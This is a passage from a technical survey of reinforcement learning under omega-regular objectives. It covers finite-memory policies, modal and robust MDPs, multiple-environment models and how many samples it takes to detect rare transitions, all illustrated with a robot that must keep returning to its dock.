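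The second requirement is easy to overlook. Kazemi and colleagues combine average reward with an omega-regular objective using a random signal that comes with probability $\beta$ at each step. Until the signal comes, the agent collects ordinary reward. Afterwards it receives a penalty at every step until it makes progress on the objective. If $\beta$ is small enough and the penalties are set to match, the best policy satisfies the objective with the highest possible probability and has an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best. To remove the $\varepsilon$, they let $\beta$ shrink over time. Their theorem requires only that $\beta$ go to zero, which is not enough. If $\beta = 2^{-i}$ at step $i$, the signal almost surely comes only finitely often, and after the last signal the agent may never visit its goal again. A slower decrease such as $\beta = 1/i$ avoids this because the signal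 almost surely comes infinitely often.

### What finite memory costs

The agent just described stores counts that grow without limit and follows ever longer phases. No real machine can do this forever, but without it an agent sometimes cannot achieve the best average.

Suppose a wait earned 0.6 instead of 0.4. Waiting forever would then have the highest average, but the robot still has to visit the Dock. If it waits $K$ times between visits and otherwise drives fast, it averages

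$$\frac{0.6K+1}{K+2.25},$$

which is within 0.01 of 0.6 once $K$ is at least 33 but never equal to it. A robot that raises $K$ after every visit averages exactly 0.6 and almost surely keeps returning. Kazemi and colleagues prove with a similar example of two states that a finite-memory policy can't do this. If it almost surely keeps visiting the goal, it spends a positive share of its time on those visits.

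The finite-memory policy of Křetínský and colleagues explores once for a long time and computes the best policy for its estimates. It then alternates forever between $O$ steps of this policy and $n$ steps of exploration. The later exploration doesn't change the estimates and serves only to keep the goal within reach. It reduces the reward by a small fixed share. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for this loss and for small estimation errors, and $\gamma$ allows for the chance that the first exploration was badly misleading.

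The unlucky robot that wrongly prefers waiting to driving now waits for $O$ steps, explores for three, reaches the Dock with probability about 0.83, and goes back to waiting. It keeps earning about 0.4 instead of 0.444, but it almost surely returns to the Dock infinitely often.

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) mixes the two activities more finely by making the lowest-cost policy slightly random at every step. In its example, choosing uniformly at random inside a good component has an average cost of 5 per step. The lowest-cost deterministic policy has a cost of 4 but never visits the accepting state. A policy that almost always follows the lowest-cost route, and occasionally picks another action of the component, visits that state infinitely often at a cost as close to 4 as desired. The agent doesn't know which transitions are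 possible, but it can sample any action in any state of a simulator. It therefore has only a PAC guarantee on the probability of satisfying the specification.

### One choice that the agent can't revise

Exploring forever is safe only if the component is good. Suppose a bridge with priority 3 connects the building to a second one with its own Dock and Corridor. The two buildings and the bridge form one end component whose largest priority is odd, so the robot may cross the bridge any finite number of times but must eventually stop crossing. Each building contains a good end component.

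The robot can still learn about both. It explores everything for a fixed number of steps, estimates the best average reward in each good part and picks the part with the highest estimate. It then moves at random until it reaches that part, where it switches to the finite-memory policy for good components. It almost surely reaches the chosen part, so the parity objective holds almost surely even if another part has a higher average reward.

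More memory would not improve this result. Any winning robot almost surely crosses the bridge for the last time at some point. After that, it can collect no more data about the building it left, and the finite data it already has can be misleading with positive probability. Therefore, no policy can guarantee a nearly optimal reward with probability one in every such MDP. Nor can a policy guarantee exactly the best reward with high probability, because the two buildings may be so nearly equal that its choice is little better than chance.

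In an MDP with several MECs, the agent follows a winning policy until it enters a MEC that contains a good end component, and applies the same procedure there. Křetínský and colleagues prove that parity again holds almost surely. Given that the run ends up in a particular MEC, its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for that MEC with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The agent may still have settled in a poor MEC when a better one was available. Křetínský and colleagues leave open which MECs to try and in what order, and compare the question to the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller discovers that a road is blocked only on reaching it.

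### Winning on every run

Some owners might want the parity objective to hold surely, which none of the robot's policies achieves so far. Suppose a crew can tow the robot from the Corridor to the Dock with certainty, but the tow earns no reward. The policy of always taking the tow meets the objective surely, and the robot can use it as a fallback while it tries to earn more.

In a good component, the robot follows the policy with unlimited memory and checks, over longer and longer windows of time, whether it has seen the largest priority. Window $k$ is long enough that the check fails with probability at most $2^{-k}$. If a check fails, the robot switches to the fallback forever. Every run satisfies the objective, either because the robot switched or because it passed every check. If the windows are numbered from 8, the probability of ever switching is at most $\tfrac{1}{256}+\tfrac{1}{512}+\dots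 = \tfrac{1}{128}$.

For a Büchi objective, the robot can take a single tow to the Dock after a failed check and then go back to learning. It still visits the Dock infinitely often on every run. Almost surely, only finitely many checks fail, so the tows don't lower its long-run average.

With more priorities, a permanent loss of reward can be unavoidable. Suppose a robot can patrol a route with priority 2 for no reward, or take a lift. The lift leads with equal probability to a ramp with priority 3 or a repair shop with priority 4, both of which lead back to the lift, and every step of the trip earns 1. Taking the lift forever wins almost surely and averages 1. But if the lift led to the ramp every time, the robot would lose unless it eventually stopped taking the lift for good. A robot that has to win surely must therefore give up the lift for good after some finite run of ramps. Such a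 run has positive probability, so the robot averages 0 with positive probability. Křetínský and colleagues prove with a small MDP of their own that, even in a good component, it may be impossible to satisfy parity surely and also earn the best reward with probability one.

If the component is not good, the agent explores, chooses a good part and tries to reach it, as before. It switches to the fallback if it hasn't arrived within a set time or if the exploration missed a possible transition. The preparation is also harder, because finding the states from which an agent can win surely means solving a parity game. The paper cites a quasi-polynomial algorithm for this, whereas finding the states for almost-sure winning takes only polynomial time.

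### A policy that forgets

The 2018 paper also contains an error. Its Proposition 9 states that, even without a parity objective, no finite-memory policy can almost surely come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in every case. The reasoning seems convincing because finite memory holds only a finite sample, which could always be unrepresentative.

Kretínský, Michel and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward*, disprove this with a simple change. Their policy explores for $L$ steps, follows the best policy for its estimates for $O$ steps, then erases everything it has learned and starts again. If the whole MDP is one end component with known support, then for every $\varepsilon$ one can compute $L$ and $O$ so that the average reward is almost surely within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

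A single sample may be misleading, but the policy soon discards it and collects a new one. In the robot example, a robot that makes 20 fast drives in each exploration phase misjudges them in 13% of its episodes and then waits instead of driving. Leaving aside the time spent exploring, it averages about 0.439 instead of 0.444. If it kept its first estimate forever, it would have a 13% chance of averaging only 0.4.

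With finite memory, the agent still cannot guarantee the exact optimum. In the 2020 paper's counterexample, one action averages 0.5 and another averages an unknown $p$. If a policy with $k$ memory states ever chooses the first action with certainty on $k+1$ visits in a row, some memory state must repeat. The policy is then in a loop and never tries the second action again, which is a mistake if $p=0.75$. If this never happens, the policy keeps choosing the second action a positive share of the time, which is a mistake if $p=0.25$.

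The theorem about forgetting has no parity constraint, but in a good end component the same policy also satisfies parity almost surely. By the earlier argument, each exploration phase gives the robot a new chance, of at least $\mu$, to see the largest priority. Finite memory is therefore enough for both almost-sure parity and an almost surely near-optimal reward. The same policy would fail in the example with the bridge between two buildings, because a robot that keeps forgetting everything and exploring again would go on crossing the bridge forever. It could forget safely only after settling in one building, when it could no longer switch to the other.

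In simulations with three episodes of 1,000 exploration and 10,000 exploitation steps, the policy averaged 0.739 in an MDP where 0.75 was possible. In another MDP, reaching the best rewards required a transition with probability 0.001. Most of the 150 runs never made that transition while exploring, and the average was only 0.262, although values close to 1 were possible. Exploring for as long as the theorem prescribes, which depends on $p_{\min}$, would have prevented this.

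### How long learning takes

The prescribed exploration times are enormous. Křetínský and colleagues give a bound that is exponential in the number of states and polynomial in the number of actions, $1/p_{\min}$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\ln(1/\gamma)$. The exponential factor is $1/\mu$, their bound on the number of $n$-step phases needed for one sample of a given action.

For the robot's good component with $\varepsilon=\gamma=0.05$, the formulas in the proof require about 13 billion samples of each action and some $10^{15}$ steps. The robot would actually collect these samples more than 2,000 times sooner, because exploration takes it to the Ramp about once every 36 steps. It would also need far fewer samples to tell fast driving from waiting.

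For some MDPs, though, the exponential time is unavoidable. In the row of forty doors described earlier, an agent can't estimate what happens behind the last door until it has got through that door, which takes trillions of attempts on average, whatever statistical method the agent uses.

A more regular model can make learning much faster. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) considers a processor that serves several recurring tasks. Hard tasks must never miss a deadline, while soft tasks incur a penalty when they do. The scheduler knows the deadlines and the possible arrival and computation times, but not the probabilities of those times. The MDP may have more than $10^{20}$ states, yet the scheduler has only two probability distributions per task to learn. If all tasks are soft, polynomially many steps are enough for learning.

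Hard tasks restrict what the scheduler can observe. It learns how long a soft job takes only by finishing it, and it may have to interrupt the job to meet a hard deadline. In one example, a hard task arrives every four units of time and must run immediately for two units. A soft task arrives every three units, takes one or two units and must finish within two units of arriving. The scheduler can guarantee to finish only one soft job in four, the one that arrives at time 6 in each cycle of 12, but those jobs provide all the samples it needs. In other systems, there is no time at which the scheduler can guarantee to finish a soft job, and safe learning may then be impossible.

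Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that the part of the model in which hard deadlines remain safe is always a single maximal end component. A scheduler that picks safe actions at random therefore almost surely keeps returning to any moment at which it can safely take a sample. This may take exponentially long, so they also give a stronger condition that guarantees polynomial time. In their experiments, a deep reinforcement learning program with no filter still missed some hard deadlines after long training, despite a very high penalty for missing them.

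If someone can reset the agent after a failure, its total loss is a natural measure of how badly it performs during learning. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives an algorithm that learns over many episodes from the same starting state. The loss in each episode is the best possible probability of satisfying the specification minus the current policy's probability of satisfying it. The regret is the sum of these losses over $K$ episodes. With high confidence, it grows only in proportion to about $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

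Individual episodes may still end in the Pit, so this guarantee applies to a series of attempts and not to one endless run. Regret is also uninformative for an agent that starts in the winning region and knows the support, because the memoryless winning policy succeeds with probability one and therefore has zero regret from the first episode, without any learning. The algorithm is useful where the best achievable probability of success is below one, as on the icy Ramp, or where the agent doesn't yet know the graph of possible transitions.

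## What if it is not known which transitions exist?

The owner's list of possible transitions may be incomplete. Suppose nobody knows whether a fast drive can end in the Pit, because the railing beside the Corridor may or may not be strong enough to stop a robot at full speed. Everything else is as before.

If the railing always holds, "fast" belongs to the good end component. If the railing can break, the first step of the winning-region algorithm has to delete "fast" along with "jump". An owner who needlessly forbids fast driving has a robot that visits the Dock every 3 steps instead of every 2.25, while one who wrongly allows it loses the robot. Even if only one fast drive in a thousand breaks the railing, a robot that always drives fast almost surely ends in the Pit, like the jumping robot.

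With one doubtful transition, the owner can run the algorithm twice, once with the transition and once without it. Thirty doubtful transitions allow up to about a billion supports. Even if the robot can win in every one of them, it may need a different policy for each, and it doesn't know which support is real.

### Must, may and cannot

Kretínský and colleagues, who introduced the policy that forgets, also study agents that don't know exactly which transitions exist. In their modal MDP, a must transition has positive probability, a may transition may have zero or positive probability, and any other transition has probability zero. The true support contains every must transition and an unknown subset of the may transitions, and every action has at least one outcome. The agent also knows the lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the positive probabilities.

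The agent can't compute the end components of the true MDP, because it doesn't know the support. Kretínský and colleagues replace them with two notions, one optimistic and one cautious. Call an outcome of an action conceivable if the transition to it is a must or a may transition. A possible end component is a set $S$ of states with chosen actions such that

- all must outcomes of every chosen action lie in $S$, and so does at least one conceivable outcome;
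- the conceivable transitions of the chosen actions connect every state in $S$ to every other.

A safe end component with respect to a state $s_0$ in $S$ has to satisfy stricter conditions:

- all conceivable outcomes of every chosen action lie in $S$;
- whichever may transitions exist, the chosen actions provide a path from every state in $S$ to $s_0$;
- the conceivable transitions of the chosen actions connect every state in $S$ to every other.

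The Dock, the Corridor and the Ramp, with "fast" among their actions, form a possible end component, since the railing might hold. They don't form a safe one, because driving fast could take the agent out of the set. Every end component of the true MDP is a possible end component, so an agent that considers all the possible ones misses no true end component. A safe end component need not be a true end component, because it may contain a state that the agent can never reach from $s_0$, as long as the way back from that state is certain.

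### Computing both kinds

With only two changes, the standard algorithm for MECs finds the largest possible end components. The changed algorithm forms the strongly connected groups from all conceivable transitions, and it keeps an action in a group only if the group contains all the action's must outcomes and at least one of its conceivable outcomes.

The largest safe end component with respect to $s_0$ is harder to find, because a way back to $s_0$ must exist under every allowed support. The algorithm works backwards from $s_0$, which avoids the exponential time needed to check the supports one by one.

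1. Let $S$ contain all states. An action is usable if all its conceivable outcomes lie in $S$.
2. Make a list that starts with $s_0$ alone. Add any state in $S$ with a usable action that is certain to have an outcome on the list. This is certain if some must outcome is on the list, or if all conceivable outcomes are. Continue until the list stops growing.
3. Remove from $S$ every state that is not on the list, and repeat from step 1 until $S$ stops shrinking.
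4. Keep only the states that are reachable from $s_0$ through conceivable transitions of usable actions.

Step 2 leaves out a state only if some allowed support cuts it off from $s_0$. For each usable action in an omitted state, all the must outcomes and at least one conceivable outcome lie outside the list. The support made up of only the outcomes outside the list is therefore allowed, and it leaves no path to $s_0$. According to the paper's supplementary material, the running time of both algorithms is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of conceivable transitions.

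### From a safe component to the goal

Kretínský and colleagues use these components to earn reward. They don't discuss unsafe states or Büchi objectives in their paper, so the following argument is not theirs, though it relies only on their definition.

Suppose the unsafe states have been removed as before, treating every may transition as real, and what remains has a safe end component with respect to a goal state $g$. Suppose also that the component is non-trivial, meaning that $g$ has at least one chosen action. Then choosing uniformly at random among the chosen actions keeps the agent safe and almost surely brings it back to $g$ infinitely often, whichever may transitions exist. By the first condition, no conceivable outcome of a chosen action leads out of the component, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state. By the second, the true support contains a path to $g$ from every state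 in the component, so the random policy almost surely keeps returning to $g$, as in any end component. The policy is the same for every support, so the agent doesn't need to find out which one is real.

For the robot, removing the Pit also removes "jump" and "fast". The list in step 2 starts with the Dock. The Corridor is added because the Dock is known to be a possible outcome of "slow", and then the Lobby and the Ramp are added. The Storeroom stays off the list, so "shortcut" is no longer usable. The next pass changes nothing. Without "fast", only the Corridor is reachable from the Dock, so the safe component consists of the Dock and the Corridor with "go", "slow" and "wait". The robot keeps its guarantee but can no longer achieve its best average.

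The robot can also win if it starts in the Lobby or the Ramp, which are outside the component, because "enter" and "back" almost surely lead to the Corridor. Step 4 removes these states only because the robot can't return to them.

Now suppose we also don't know whether slow driving ever reaches the Dock, perhaps because the slow gear is too weak to climb a step in the floor. The first pass still lists the Corridor because of "shortcut". The second pass can't use "shortcut", and "slow" is no longer certain to lead anywhere useful, so the Corridor is removed. The Lobby and the Ramp are removed next because they lead only to the Corridor. The Dock then has no usable action, so nothing non-trivial is left.

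The robot should still try driving slowly. Trying is harmless, and if the gear is strong enough, always driving slowly wins. The first successful slow drive proves that the transition exists. The robot can then treat it as a must transition, and the Dock and the Corridor form an end component again. However, no finite number of fast drives can prove that the railing will hold.

The argument's condition is sufficient, but not always necessary when there are several goal states. Suppose an unlabelled lift certainly takes the robot from the Corridor to one of two docks, but nobody knows which, and both docks lead back to the Corridor. Neither dock has a non-trivial safe end component, because the lift might never go to that dock. Yet the robot visits a dock every second step. Starting the list in step 2 with all goal states, and removing any that have no usable action left, would solve this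 problem.

### The reward for taking the risk

An agent that is also meant to earn a high average reward has to decide how much of an uncertain region to explore. Kretínský and colleagues study two versions of their forgetful policy, one bold and one cautious, that differ in where they explore.

The bold policy explores all of the largest possible end component around it. Their Theorem 4 states that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, one can compute phase lengths for which the average reward is almost surely within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the true MEC where the run ends up. The agent can choose these lengths in advance because they depend on $p_{\min}$ and the size of the model but not on its transitions.

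The cautious policy explores only the largest safe end component with respect to its starting state. By Theorem 5, its average reward is almost surely within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy can earn if it must stay in the starting state's MEC under every allowed support. If the starting state is the goal and the unsafe states have been removed, the cautious policy is also safe and almost surely keeps returning to the goal, because each exploration phase gives it a new chance to do so.

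In a five-state experiment, one state is a trap that yields 0.1 per step forever. A neighbouring state gives a high reward but has an uncertain transition into the trap. The best policy avoids that neighbour and averages 0.9, but it uses a transition that, as far as the agent knows, might have no way back.

| Policy | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the true model | 0.9 |
| Cautious policy | about 0.3 |
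| Bold policy | 0.1 |

The bold policy sometimes finds the best behaviour and follows it for a whole phase. It then discards what it learned and explores again, so almost every run eventually falls into the trap. Theorem 4 still holds, because 0.1 is the best average available in the trap. The figures in the table are long-run values. The simulations lasted only three episodes, and many of the bold runs had not yet fallen into the trap, while the cautious runs averaged 0.284.

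The corresponding bold policy for the robot would keep testing the railing. If a fast drive can break the railing, the robot almost surely ends in the Pit, and only then learns that the transition existed.

### An adversary that picks the probabilities

A may transition either exists or doesn't, and this never changes. In a robust MDP, by contrast, each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of allowed distributions over next states. At every step the agent chooses an action, and an adversarial environment then picks any distribution from the set, possibly a different one each time. The agent must win with probability one whatever the environment does.

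Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, reduce everything that their algorithms need to know about these sets to two yes-or-no questions, which they call oracles. For a state $s$ and a set $B$ of states, they ask whether the agent or the environment can force a positive probability of entering $B$ in the next step:

$$\text{agent: } \exists a\ \forall \delta \in \mathcal P(s,a):\ \delta(B) > 0, \qquad \text{environment: } \forall a\ \exists \delta \in \mathcal P(s,a):\ \delta(B) > 0.$$

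Suppose driving slowly succeeds with probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and driving fast breaks the railing with probability between 0 and 0.01. In the Corridor, the robot can force a chance of reaching the Dock by driving slowly. The environment can't force a chance of reaching the Pit, because the robot doesn't have to drive fast.

Asking the agent's question repeatedly, starting from a target set, gives the agent's positive attractor. This is the set of all states from which the agent can force a positive probability of ever reaching the target. The environment has an attractor of its own. The algorithm for reaching a target almost surely uses both in a loop:

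1. Find the states outside the agent's attractor to the target.
2. Compute the environment's attractor to those states.
3. Delete that attractor, along with every action that could lead into it.
4. Repeat until step 1 finds nothing.

With the Dock as the target, the first pass deletes the Pit and the Storeroom, along with the actions "jump", "shortcut" and "fast". The second pass deletes nothing. The robot can therefore reach the Dock almost surely from the Lobby, the Corridor and the Ramp, which agrees with the modal analysis.

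Theorem 3.3 states that the loop is correct and needs at most on the order of $n^3$ questions for $n$ states. It also states that one pure memoryless policy reaches the target almost surely from every remaining state, and that winning with probability arbitrarily close to one is no easier than winning almost surely. The proof resembles the one for end components and uses a lower bound on the probability of success that holds whatever the environment does.

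The sets must be compact, which here means that they include their limits. A probability that is positive throughout a compact set has a positive minimum there. Without that minimum, the environment could make slow driving less likely to succeed with each attempt, and every attempt might fail.

For parity objectives, the algorithm applies the same idea recursively. It takes the states from which the agent can't guarantee a positive probability of reaching the largest priority, which we may assume is even. Among these, it finds the states from which the environment can win almost surely with the remaining priorities. It deletes the environment's attractor to them and repeats. If the only priorities are 1 and 2, none of the states it takes has priority 2, so the environment wins from all of them, and the algorithm is the loop above with the goal states as the target. Theorem 3.5 again gives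 a pure memoryless policy and the same equivalence. The algorithm needs at most on the order of $n^{d+2}$ questions, where $d$ is the largest priority, and a variant needs only quasi-polynomially many.

Asadi and colleagues tested the reachability algorithm on slippery grids and on 24 standard models, with uncertainty sets of three shapes and three sizes and a one-minute time limit. It solved 426 of 432 instances. An earlier policy-iteration method solved 81, but it can't handle one of the three shapes. On the 288 instances that both methods accept, the reachability algorithm solved 283. The earlier method also computes a long-run average reward, which is more than the question requires. In the parity tests, the robot on the grid had to keep alternating between the left and right edges. The simple recursive algorithm solved all 135 instances, and the variant with the better worst-case bound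 solved 120.

The shape of the uncertainty set can by itself determine which states are safe. A common set contains every distribution within some distance of an estimate, where the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If nothing else restricts where an action can lead, the set includes distributions that send the robot from the Corridor into the Pit with a tiny probability, whatever the robot does. No state outside the Pit would then be safe. If the allowed distance is 1 or more, the set also allows slow driving to fail every time, since moving probability 0.5 from the Dock to the Corridor changes two probabilities by 0.5 each. A designer who uses such sets still has to specify which transitions are impossible and which are certain.

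### When the intervals exclude zero

Interval MDPs, which give each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability, illustrate this requirement clearly. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if every transition has either a lower bound above zero or an upper bound of zero, so the environment can change the probabilities but not the support. Whether a state wins almost surely then depends only on ordinary end components, and good-for-MDPs automata still work. With such an automaton, the analysis takes polynomial time.

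A single interval such as $[0, 0.01]$ for the railing makes the model unstable, and the analysis becomes a game against the environment. Good-for-MDPs automata may then give wrong results, so the product needs a good-for-games automaton, whose choices can be made from the past alone even against an opponent.

In an ordinary MDP, the best probability of meeting a parity objective equals the best probability of reaching the winning region. This equality can also fail when it is not known which transitions exist. Bahmani and colleagues give an unstable model in which the agent can win with probability 2/3 but reach the winning region with probability only 1/3. The environment can keep the agent out of that region by always sending it back to the same state, but the agent wins if this goes on forever.

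Bahmani and colleagues remark that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because they give every observed transition a positive probability. This is true of the learned model, but that model can lack transitions that the learner has never observed, so stability makes the analysis easy only once it is settled which transitions exist. For example, after 1,000 fast drives without an accident, a learned model may be stable and contain no transition to the Pit, even if the railing can break.

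### The environment's end components

A robust MDP can also be turned into an ordinary stochastic game in which the environment picks a corner of the uncertainty set, but the set can have millions of corners. In a family of examples from Bahmani and colleagues, a single action with 21 possible outcomes gives a set with nearly 3.9 million.

Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the two kinds of model are equivalent, even when the players only partly observe the state. They also show that fully observed robust MDPs can be solved in linear time for almost-sure safety and reachability, and in quadratic time for Büchi objectives. These bounds are in the size of an input that lists all the corners, so they don't conflict with the cubic number of questions above, which is for a method that doesn't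 list them.

When the agent can't win almost surely, the best probability of winning it can achieve still matters. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) computes this probability exactly when linear inequalities define the allowed transition distributions. The method first fixes a memoryless policy for the agent, so that only the environment still has choices, and then looks for the environment's end components. These are sets of states where the environment can use allowed distributions to keep the run forever while visiting every state infinitely often. If the largest priority in one of these sets is odd, the environment can make the agent lose there with probability one. The agent's probability of winning with this policy is therefore the probability that it avoids all such sets when the environment tries to steer it into one.

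Suppose the robot always drives slowly. If the environment can lower the probability of success to zero, the Corridor alone is an end component for the environment. Its largest priority is 1, so the robot loses. If the probability of success must be at least 0.1, no allowed distribution keeps the robot in the Corridor, so the only end component the environment can use is the Dock and the Corridor together, whose largest priority is 2.

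For a fixed policy, this computation takes polynomial time. The full algorithm improves the agent's policy step by step until it can't be improved further, which takes polynomial space. Deciding whether the agent can achieve a given probability is in both NP and coNP, and at least as hard as the same question for stochastic parity games. In experiments on models with many outcomes per action, the method was 10 to 100 times faster than the translation into a game on the largest models both could solve. On grids with at most three outcomes per action, it was about ten times slower, because the game stays small there.

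### One of several known models

An adversary that can change its choice at every step may be more hostile than the real world. Suppose the robot can reach the Dock only through a west door or an east door, and exactly one of them is permanently locked. The unlocked door lets the robot through with probability one half at each attempt, and the locked one always leaves it in the Corridor. If each door is marked as doubtful, neither the modal nor the robust analysis finds a strategy that works, because the modal analysis allows for both doors being locked and the robust analysis lets the adversary lock whichever door the robot tries. But a robot that alternates between the doors almost surely keeps getting through.

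Raskin and Sankur introduced multiple-environment MDPs for situations like this. The agent has a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is the true model throughout, and a single policy must achieve the objective in all of them. They criticize models with independent choices at each step as overly pessimistic, because these ignore what the agent learns from its history.

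In the door example, the history helps only because the two locks are linked. Asadi and colleagues (2026) prove that the environment always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever a given state and action recur, which makes it a single fixed MDP. So if the doubtful transitions can exist in any combination and an adversary can prevent almost-sure winning, some fixed combination also prevents it, and learning cannot help there. For two independent locks, that is the combination with both doors locked. The prospect of learning can therefore enlarge the winning region, as computed before the first step, only if the owner can rule out some combinations.

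For two models and a target to reach, Raskin and Sankur's algorithm first finds the states from which the agent can win almost surely in each model. It keeps only the states from which the agent can remain within this set whichever model is true, and checks that the agent can still win in each model under this restriction. The agent then tosses a fair coin at every step to decide which model's winning policy to follow. Every so often, it follows the right policy for enough steps in a row to have a chance of reaching the target, and the restriction ensures that it can still win after following the wrong one. The robot with two doors needs this coin or some memory, because always trying the same door fails in one of the two models.

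Chatterjee and colleagues treat parity objectives and any number of models. A transition is revealing if it is possible in some models but not in others. Once the agent observes one, it can permanently rule out the models in which that transition is impossible. The algorithm therefore first solves the problem for each smaller set of models that can remain after a revealing transition, and marks the transition as winning or losing accordingly. It then looks for the largest region in which the agent can stay whatever the model, and can win in each model separately.

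In this region the agent tries the models in turn. It follows the winning policy for one model for as many steps as there are states. If it reaches an end component where that policy would stay and win, it follows the policy forever. Otherwise it tries the next model. This works even if the agent settles on the wrong model. The end component contains no revealing transition, so all its transitions also exist in the true model. If the true model has no others there, the agent wins, because the outcome depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities. If the true model has another transition that leads out, the agent almost surely takes it eventually. This reveals that the assumed model was wrong and leads to a state from which the agent can still win.

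Suilen (2024) argues in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* that these problems are moderately complex because the list of candidate models can only shrink. The recursion is never deeper than the number of models, so polynomial space is enough. In a partially observable MDP, by contrast, the agent can lose track of its state repeatedly.

| Model | Almost-sure Büchi objective | Almost-sure parity objective |
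|---|---|---|
| One known MDP | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Robust MDP, corners listed | quadratic time | in NP and coNP |
| Fixed number of candidate MDPs | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Any number of candidate MDPs | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Partially observable MDP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

The number of candidate models makes the problem hard. Chatterjee and colleagues give a running time that contains the factor $2^{|E|}$ for $|E|$ models, although models with the same support count only once. Ten independent doubtful transitions give up to 1,024 supports, so this algorithm cannot replace the modal one, but it suits an owner with a short list of specific suspicions. For reaching a target, *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) reports an algorithm that outperformed methods for partially observable MDPs on a broad set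 of benchmarks.

### When the only evidence is that nothing happened

In a robust MDP, winning with probability arbitrarily close to one implies winning almost surely, but this implication doesn't hold with several candidate models. The card game with the duplicate card showed why it fails when the models differ in their frequencies. Raskin and Sankur calculate that if a transition has probability $d_1$ in one model and $d_2$ in the other, then $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(d_2-d_1)^2$ trials are enough to identify the model with error at most $\varepsilon$. For example, about 920 slow drives are enough for the robot to tell a slow gear that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time, with an error of at most 1%.

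The two notions also differ when the missing evidence is a transition that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the owner knows that one of two models is true. In the first, the slow gear works and the shortcut always ends in the Storeroom. In the second, the slow gear never gets the robot to the Dock and the shortcut always does. Every other route is closed in both models. The robot can drive slowly twenty times and take the shortcut only if all twenty attempts fail. In the second model, it wins for certain. In the first, it gets stuck in the Storeroom only if all twenty attempts fail, which has a probability below one in a million.

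More attempts lower this risk, but no finite number removes it. A robot that never takes the shortcut loses in the second model, and one that might take it after a finite run of failures has a positive probability of losing in the first. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can win with probability arbitrarily close to one is also PSPACE-complete, and takes polynomial time when the number of models is fixed. This is no harder to compute than almost-sure winning, but the robot must accept a small risk of concluding too early that a transition doesn't exist.

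## Can the missing structure be learned from samples?

Suppose the owner has a simulator, in which the robot can fall into the Pit as often as necessary without harming anyone. The owner knows the states, the actions, the goal and the unsafe state, but not which transitions are possible. We assume that the simulator is accurate, because if its programmer forgot the fall from the Ramp, no number of simulated jumps would reveal it.

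Since seeing a transition once proves that it exists, the sampled model contains no false transitions, but it may lack some true ones.

### How long a rare transition stays hidden

If a transition has probability $p$, it stays unseen in $N$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^N$. To bring this down to $\delta$, the owner needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

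trials. This is where the earlier figure of 299 jumps comes from, for a fall with probability 0.01 and a confidence of 95%.

| Probability of the transition | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra trials, because $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, but detecting rare transitions takes many, because $N$ grows in proportion to $1/p$. After $N$ trials without an accident, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident probabilities above roughly $3/N$.

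No finite $N$ makes $(1-p)^N$ zero, so the owner has to accept some risk $\delta$ that the data are misleading. If the owner knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all positive transition probabilities, the guarantee about the run can stay as strong as before. Suppose $p_{\min} = 0.01$. The robot's six states and ten state-action pairs allow at most 60 transitions. If the owner samples every pair 706 times, the probability of missing at least one possible transition is at most $60 \times 0.99^{706} < 0.05$. With 95% confidence, the sampled support is then exactly right, and the winning-region algorithm returns a policy that wins with probability one.

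The owner can also decide in advance to check a single policy. Always driving slowly uses only "enter", "go" and "slow", so the owner doesn't need to sample jumping. 586 samples of each of these three actions are enough for the same confidence, or 1,758 in total instead of 7,060.

### Why the learner must know something in advance

Without $p_{\min}$ or a similar bound, the owner can't tell how many samples are enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no method can avoid this problem.

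Their basic example amounts to a room with two buttons. One button opens a door to the goal with probability $p$ at each press. The other opens a trapdoor with the same probability, and there is no way back. Otherwise nothing happens. The learner doesn't know which button is which, and until something opens, the two look identical. If nothing has opened after $N$ presses, the learner can only guess. A learner that wants to be right with probability at least $1-\delta$ therefore needs

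$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ this is 230 presses if $p=0.01$, and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. (The first number is below 299 because half of all guesses are right.) For any $N$ the learner fixes in advance, $p$ could be so small that the learner almost certainly sees nothing. Allowing an error $\varepsilon$ in the policy doesn't help, because always pressing the right button wins with probability one and always pressing the wrong one wins with probability zero.

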